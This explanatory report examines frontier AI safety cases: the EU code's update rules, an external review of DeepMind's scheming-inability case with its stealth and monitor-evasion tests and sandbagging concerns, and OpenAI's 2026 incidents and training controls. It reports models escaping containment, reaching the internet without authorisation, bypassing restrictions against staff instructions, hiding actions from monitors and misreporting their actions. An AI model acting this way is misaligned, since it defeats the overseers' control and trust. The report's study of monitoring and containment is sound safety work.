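Besides its event-based triggers, the EU code requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. However, the chapter exempts a model whose abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, one that is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk, and one that the company will follow with a more capable model within a month. The first exemption removes the scheduled review in the situation that Stelling and colleagues describe, where the threats have changed but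 the model has not, so the company would have to notice the new threat by itself. This exemption also depends on the company knowing that the model's tendencies are unchanged, which OpenAI could not have established for sycophancy in April 2025.

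## Google DeepMind's safety case: missing documents and how long it stays valid

In May 2025, two months before the European code appeared, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They did not have the hazard analyses that normally support a safety case, and they could not tell exactly when the case would expire.

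### The claim and the tests

It is very hard to prove that a model has the right goals. DeepMind argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe damage even if its goals were wrong. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, such a model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and how people run and monitor it, and being able to use that knowledge.
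2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supported the first step partly with published arguments and partly by comparing models with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled insiders from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

The second step relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test requires the model to hide evidence of what it did, and another requires it to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring program does not detect it. In nine of the awareness tests, the model has to recognise that it cannot finish a task without changing a settings file.

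If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one does not pose this danger, so the conclusion can hold even if one set of tests is wrong. Someone who is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks awareness could be 96% sure that it lacks at least one, provided that any errors in the two judgements are independent. They may not be independent, because a model that deliberately underperformed on tests (known as sandbagging) could make both judgements wrong at once. The combined confidence might then be little better than 80%.

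### How the reviewers worked

The team came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on the case, working from DeepMind's published documents. A DeepMind researcher clarified the main claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft, but the review does not include a separate reply from DeepMind.

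Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. The team then checked each step of the logic, looked for counterexamples, worked out possible routes to harm, and assessed how strongly the test results supported the claims. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's tendency to look for confirmation that it is safe.

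Many of the problems were apparent after the first reading, once the reviewers had pooled their notes. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case then and asked for the missing information. Doing so could have saved much of the four person-months that the review took.

### Weaknesses in the argument

DeepMind had been open about the case's limitations. The reviewers list 20 objections to its logic, and DeepMind had already noted half of them.

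The most important dispute is about the first step. Barrett and colleagues point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty code. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike example is still strong, because a saboteur submitting the same update would have needed no more stealth than the people who released it by mistake.

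The system around a model can also supply an ability that the model lacks. If an engineer pastes a description of the monitoring system into a prompt, the model does not have to discover how it is monitored. The reviewers modelled a realistic deployment with eleven components, including memory, tools, logs and human overseers. DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model itself.

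Barrett and colleagues found the tests moderately convincing as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do the tasks in them, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. In one test, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected, which counts slightly against DeepMind's claim.

They also argue that behavioural tests alone can never be enough for a system this dangerous, since safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure. No developer could run that many realistic trials, so the argument supports gathering other kinds of evidence more than adding tests.

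Other findings concern departures from the rules of Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield helped develop and the team used to examine the case. A missing element in its notation makes an argument harder to check, but is much weaker evidence about the danger than the counterexamples are.

### The missing hazard analyses

In established safety engineering, each document behind a safety case builds on the one before it. Engineers use the hazard log to estimate risks, the risk estimates to set a target for each hazard, and the targets to write requirements they can test. Suppose a company will tolerate one undetected act of code sabotage in ten years, and assumes that a scheming model would make 100 attempts in that time. Its code reviewers must then catch at least 99% of those attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, the company could plant about 300 harmful changes and check that the reviewers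 miss none.

DeepMind had published no such chain for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett and colleagues do not know whether the documents exist inside the company. They filled some of the gaps themselves:

| Missing document | What the reviewers could not judge | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| System definition | Whether the case covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and overseers | Drew up their own model of the system |
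| Hazard log, with reasons to think it complete | Whether there were routes to harm beyond the sabotage of code, research and decisions that DeepMind described | Worked out four groups of routes |
| Risk targets and a rating of how critical the system is | How strong the evidence needed to be | Rated the system as highly critical |
| Safety requirements, each linked to a test | Whether the tests covered everything that mattered | Compared the tests directly with the claims |
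| Estimate of the remaining risk | Whether anyone should accept it | Left the question open |

Their own analysis found routes to severe harm that require neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one example, an engineer lets a coding assistant change the settings of a live service. The changes pass the automatic checks, a colleague approves them, and Google Cloud fails under a normal load. This defeats DeepMind's main claim as worded, which covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but not the narrower claim about scheming that the paper mostly defends.

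The missing targets limited the review most. The reviewers could say the evidence was weak, but without a target they could not measure how far it fell short. They also did not know whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, so they could only guess how many people and products a failure would affect.

The purpose of the case may explain some of this. It is unclear from DeepMind's documents whether the case supported a real decision or was research, and Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standard for a real decision. More broadly, Feakins and colleagues observe that other industries derive safety requirements from established standards and regulations, which frontier AI largely lacks.

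### Which hazards belong in the case

Feakins and colleagues also criticise frontier safety cases for identifying hazards inconsistently. An influential framework by Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Other researchers start from scheming or superintelligent models, and some include a model's ability to help people make weapons.

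These approaches confuse a hazard with the severity of its harm. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when someone can foresee billions of dollars in damage, or only when the model is also superintelligent and scheming. An ordinary hazard log would list the wrong goal in every case and then rate its severity. Analysts who include only catastrophes may leave out problems such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

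DeepMind's case has a similar difficulty because it does not define severe harm. In a separate paper, the company describes it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues had to choose their own threshold, which included more than 100 deaths in one incident. An accident that killed 500 people would count in their review but not under Clymer and colleagues' definition.

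Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case, which traces two hazardous events through development, release and later use. The events, a model deceiving its developers and a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both come from earlier work on frontier AI. The sketch shows how to document the controls for a known hazard but not how to search for others.

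### How long the case could last

DeepMind limited the case to the model's immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this limit is not tied to anything measurable, and that the case relied on the model lacking abilities the company was working to add. Customers want a model that understands its tools and surroundings, plans ahead, and can work out what other people know. The same abilities would help a model notice who is watching and hide what it is doing, so each improvement to the product could weaken the case.

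Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives results from the same group of tests for a successor model, Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved 3 of the 11 awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests, although the report mentions five stealth tests elsewhere. The company concluded that the model had not reached DeepMind's warning levels for this kind of reasoning. The company also said that the research was too new to set explicit criteria for accepting the risk, so a reader cannot tell what score would have been too high.

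The score could also rise suddenly. All but two of the awareness tests involve a settings file, so Gemini 3 Pro must have solved at least one that does. A model that learned to handle these files reliably might solve all nine.

Outside reviewers can hardly keep up with this pace. By the time Barrett and colleagues published their review in April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) had already introduced another successor.

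Google DeepMind set out its current rules in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), ten days before the review appeared. Under these rules, the company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Staff check for such improvements after each round of further training. For the most serious risks, they set "alert thresholds", which should give warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment.

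These rules partly settle when a case expires, but they depend mainly on what the model can do, so giving the same model a long-term memory might not prompt a new assessment. The rule for later versions also applies to external releases, whereas the 2025 case was about use inside the company.

The framework now includes a formal level for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches it can still be acceptable if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if DeepMind judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies involved. The second option would require DeepMind to argue about the model's goals and tendencies, which it avoided in the 2025 case.

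### A validity condition written out

Barrett and colleagues want developers to state what would make a safety case invalid. A useful validity condition contains a claim, an observation that would defeat it, and the action that follows. For a fictional coding assistant, it might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 2 of the assistant cannot find and remove restrictions on itself when our engineers use it without memory between sessions and without access to the monitoring software. |
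| Defeating observation | The assistant solves any settings-file test in more than 1 of 20 attempts; or the logs show that it changed its own permissions; or someone gives it memory or access to the monitoring software; or four months have passed. |
| Action | The safety engineer on duty removes the assistant's permission to change files on the same day. The assurance team tests the new set-up, and the safety board must approve a revised case before the permission returns. |

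The observation must be something staff will see. "The model has become deceptive" would be useless, because a model that deceived well would hide it. A capable model might also fail the settings-file tests on purpose, so the condition includes a date and two changes that people make themselves.

The threshold should leave room for the assistant to improve between assessments. Suppose the claim would be false if the assistant succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, and earlier versions had improved by up to four successes between assessments. An assistant that now succeeds once could reach five by the next assessment, which is acceptable, but one that succeeds twice could reach six, so the example sets the limit at one.

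The action needs a named person and a deadline. Otherwise the staff might notice the change, agree that the safety case no longer holds, and leave the assistant running while they write a new case.

### Updating the case with each version

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose templates for safety cases that developers revise whenever the system changes. They reviewed 112 studies and found that no more than about 10% linked safety claims to monitoring and management decisions after release. They divide claims into three main types, which an update can affect differently:

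| Type of claim | Example | What an update could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The assistant is at least as safe as the previous version | The comparison, which someone must repeat |
| Constrained | It is safe for authorised staff who use text from internal files | The limits, if the new version accepts images or web pages |
| Capability-limited | It cannot reach the internet, or does not know how to evade monitoring | An outside block may survive a change of model, but a limit within the model needs new evidence |

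DeepMind's claim was of the last type and depended on a limit within the model, so the company needed new evidence for every successor.

Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven types: tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, mathematical models of risk, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real use, and studies of a model's internal workings. DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests and user studies. Records from real use would be especially valuable for an update, because they could show whether the overseers had caught the previous version's mistakes.

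For an update, the template starts from the claim that the system "remains acceptably safe". Developers support it by showing that:

- they followed a formal procedure for making the change and could reverse it
- the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests
- continuous safety measurements remain within limits they set in advance
- someone checked and approved the revised case

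The second point can be misleading when there are few tests. Suppose one model solves 3 of 11 awareness tests, with one attempt at each. Its successor would have to solve 9 for the increase to be significant at the 5% level on a two-sided Fisher's exact test. A successor that solved 8 could pass as "not significantly worse" even though its score had more than doubled.

Elsewhere, Lee and colleagues suggest a better approach, which is to set a margin in advance, as in FDA's patient monitor example. They illustrate it with an AI system that replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 invented bids, two human reviewers disagreed in 3.0% of cases, and a human and the AI disagreed in 2.8%. The difference is less than one bid. Agreement also does not show that the scores were right, since a person and a model can make the same mistake. The example compares the AI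 with people at a single point in time, so it does not test the template for updates.

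## OpenAI in 2026: hazards that arose before release

DeepMind's safety case covered use inside the company, but most reviews of AI models take place just before release. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser, can do harm earlier because engineers give them these tools during training and testing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing hub. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about it until a week later.

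Over the following months, OpenAI announced a series of decisions about models it had not yet released:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stage of the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed on 20 July | Suspend internal use of a long-running model, then restore limited access | Limited internal use | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed |
| 7 August | Pause work on GPT-6 Astra that falls short of stricter security rules | Development | Early tests could not rule out a "critical" ability in cyberattacks |
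| Disclosed on 18 August | Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks; hold the largest planned run for longer | Training | The July incident and the early Astra results |
| 1–3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a few testers | Release candidate | Further tests confirmed the critical rating; new safeguards performed well |
| 20 September | Stop training and internal use of the most capable models | Training | A model in training gained limited internet access |
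| Late September | Cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release candidate | Worse results than GPT-6 Astra on honesty and on staying within its task |

### Failures during internal use

The long-running model can work on a problem on its own for hours or days. In one exercise in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead, found a way around its restrictions after about an hour, and published its work. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

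OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. Although the harm was slight, withdrawing a model does not retract what it has already published.

A team doing a what-if analysis could have asked what the model would do if a task's instructions contradicted the staff's instructions. The team might still have underestimated the hazard, because no earlier model had been so persistent.

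Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that can pause a session. The monitor examines the whole sequence of actions because each step can look harmless on its own. When staff replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on a machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. Analysts who score the worst plausible outcome, as Waymo does for software bugs, might have rated it more severe.

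### Stricter controls during development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already had a rule for models that become dangerous before release. A model with a High level of dangerous ability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

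On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI did not confirm the rating until 1 September, so it applied the stricter requirements for more than three weeks based on a possibility. Tightening controls before confirmation is sensible when the hazard is severe, because a developer that waited for proof would carry out its most dangerous tests under the weaker controls.

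OpenAI also had to change its monitoring. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal deployments and reinforcement-learning runs for its most advanced models, and did not monitor every other activity in which models used tools. The July agents were running an evaluation. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the models under test had weaker safeguards than those customers were using.

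OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection, about as long as the long-running model took to get around its restrictions.

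OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide.

While the largest training run was on hold, engineers trained models on a smaller scale to study their behaviour and check the safeguards. They restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

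### Two release candidates, two decisions

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested whether it would repeat the behaviour seen in July. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes simulated tasks that were very hard or impossible to solve but offered a forbidden shortcut. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcut in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

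These are large improvements, but even if Astra had passed 100 such tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The simulation also resembled an incident OpenAI already knew about. The company therefore added other safeguards, including a monitor that can stop unauthorised actions after release.

GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, did worse. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

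In April 2025, OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o because it had only testers' vague doubts to weigh against good results. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had tests that measured the unwanted tendencies, and it treated the results as a reason to cancel the release.

OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model. It could reuse some of what it knows about that base, such as which data it was trained on, but would need to repeat the tests of honesty and permission because results on both had worsened between one version and the next.

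### How training resumed

In a separate case on 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error during training and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days.

During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research environments. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, then resumed training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". This wording does not rule out a more difficult route.

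Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found flaws in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

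In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, the model has no live internet access, and OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Employees can later give it access to company code, messages and the internet, so safety depends more on how the model itself behaves.

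This resembles the chemical industry's staged studies, but a review between research and internal use comes too late to prevent harm during training.

### A safety case before training continues

OpenAI had proposed a remedy on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, although OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

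The idea is older than the incidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI's guidelines add practical detail, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups under three headings:

| Part | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Remove tasks that reward cheating; penalise models that exploit their tests; track whether a model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level that blocks further progress |
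| Containment | Use partly trained versions to attack the restricted environment and every service the model can reach, after a safety analysis of doing so |
| Monitoring | Detect nearly all harmful actions; alert a person on call; keep records that the model cannot alter |

One alignment measure is to give the automatic graders that reward a model no access to its written reasoning. If they had access, the model might learn to write reasoning that earned high scores while continuing to cheat, and the monitors would lose a useful source of evidence.

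Under the proposal, several senior managers would also review the case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Training would pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time. Developers would record where they had used a model's output, for instance to create training data or grade other models, so that they could undo the effects if the model later proved misaligned.

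These guidelines cover reinforcement learning only, so internal and external deployment need separate reviews.

### What the case can contain when the model does not exist

Before a run starts, nobody can test the finished model. The case can instead argue that training is safe under certain limits and that staff will stop it before those limits become inadequate. For a fictional coding agent that needs 30 days of training, the main parts might look like this:

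| Part | Possible wording | Evidence before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | The agent cannot reach the live internet or any customer's data. | The strongest existing models tried to get out and failed. |
| Forecast | It will solve about 40% of our escape tests by the end, and no more than 60%. | The last three models solved 10%, 20% and 30%. |
| Intermediate tests | We will test a saved version every three days. | The tests worked on earlier models. |
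| Stopping conditions | We will stop if a version solves more than 45%, if it makes any unapproved outside connection, or if a serious alert goes unanswered for 30 minutes. | In drills, staff stopped a run within the time allowed. |

The escape tests measure how well a model can get out of a restricted environment. Suppose the developer has evidence that its containment can hold models that solve up to 60% of them. The stopping threshold has to be lower because the model keeps improving between tests. If the score can rise by up to three percentage points a day and each test takes two days, the developer could test a version just below the threshold and then train for five more days before the next result arrives. The model could gain 15 points in that time, so the threshold should be 45%.

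Pausing training during each test would allow a threshold of 51%, because tested versions would be only three days of training apart. But the nine pauses would add 18 days to the 30-day run. The developer can therefore choose between a slower run and a greater chance of having to stop it.

The forecast is probably the weakest part. Three earlier scores on a straight line do not guarantee that the fourth will fall on it, so the example allows for 60% as well as 40%. OpenAI favours basing common capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity could therefore be a poor guide to a training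 run that mainly improves reasoning.

Tendencies are even harder to forecast. A developer extrapolating the trend from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to respect its limits at least as well as GPT-6 Astra did, but it respected them less well. The intermediate tests and stopping conditions matter because such forecasts can fail. As with the validity conditions for DeepMind's case, staff must be able to see when each stopping condition is met and know who has to act.

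### Is early evidence strong enough?

A critic could object that a safety case written before training relies on guesses about a model that does not exist yet. Feakins and colleagues' term "paper safety" would fit a safety case whose real purpose was to keep an expensive training run going.

The early case has to support a much narrower claim than a case for release. The fictional developer only has to show that the next three days of training are acceptable inside a closed environment, not that its agent will behave well with millions of customers. It gathers new evidence before continuing, and it can test the environment thoroughly before the model exists.

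This reply is good only if the containment is strong. OpenAI's containment failed in July and September, and its agents found more ways out during the second pause. Monitoring is meant to catch what containment misses, but InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found models harder to monitor as they become more capable, so success with an earlier model is weaker evidence that the safeguards will work on its successor. The early case is most convincing when it leaves a wide margin and does not depend on a single safeguard.

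### The cost of stopping

OpenAI acknowledges that safety reviews slow development. In August, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used for the inference (running the model to produce output) it monitored. By December, it was also describing its pause as a competitive disadvantage because it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards.

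Skipping reviews can also cause delays. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and both followed incidents. Nobody can show that an earlier safety case would have prevented them, but a planned test of the research environment might have found some of the same flaws without halting so much work at once.

OpenAI reduced the disruption in August by assessing activities individually and prioritizing safety research when it moved work to more secure systems. A developer could likewise reserve the full safety case for its most capable models with access to tools and use a short screen for small experiments.

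The competitive disadvantage is harder for one company to solve alone. OpenAI proposes common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing a capability threshold. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Companies would still need a way to check one another's claims. InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from internal code.

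### The developer as its own judge

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Giving several senior managers a veto would be an improvement, because any one of them with serious doubts could stop a run. But they would all still work for OpenAI, and those responsible for the run might also be responsible for its schedule. The guidelines try to counter this by making such managers accountable for safety in their performance reviews.

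Outside assessors can provide a stronger check. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments concern models during training and internal use. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions
- demanding tests do not provoke subversion
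- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

The claims depend on one another, because a record of internal use with no known attempts is much less reassuring if the monitors cannot detect such reasoning.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

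Even so, the pilot by METR and Redwood shows the value of outside access, since the two groups found weaknesses in a system OpenAI relied on. Their reviews would be easier to compare across companies if developers agreed on what counts as good evidence. OpenAI supports international standards for such evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

### What other developers do before internal use

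METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that even early company policies typically called for evaluations during training, as well as before and after deployment. The policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. The evaluations mostly measured dangerous abilities, which helps companies decide when to tighten security but does not show whether a model will stay within its limits.

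Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, went further on this point. It called for an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. In 2026 Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it said was independent of any safety incidents.

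Google DeepMind's safety case for internal use came before OpenAI's proposal. But Google DeepMind's 2026 rules tie the full assessment of a new model to its external release, as the EU code does. If a model reaches an alert threshold, company councils review the response.

OpenAI had a similar gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied risk assessment to externally deployed models, but only "in some cases" to internal ones. OpenAI's November rules require a review before any model moves from research to internal use.
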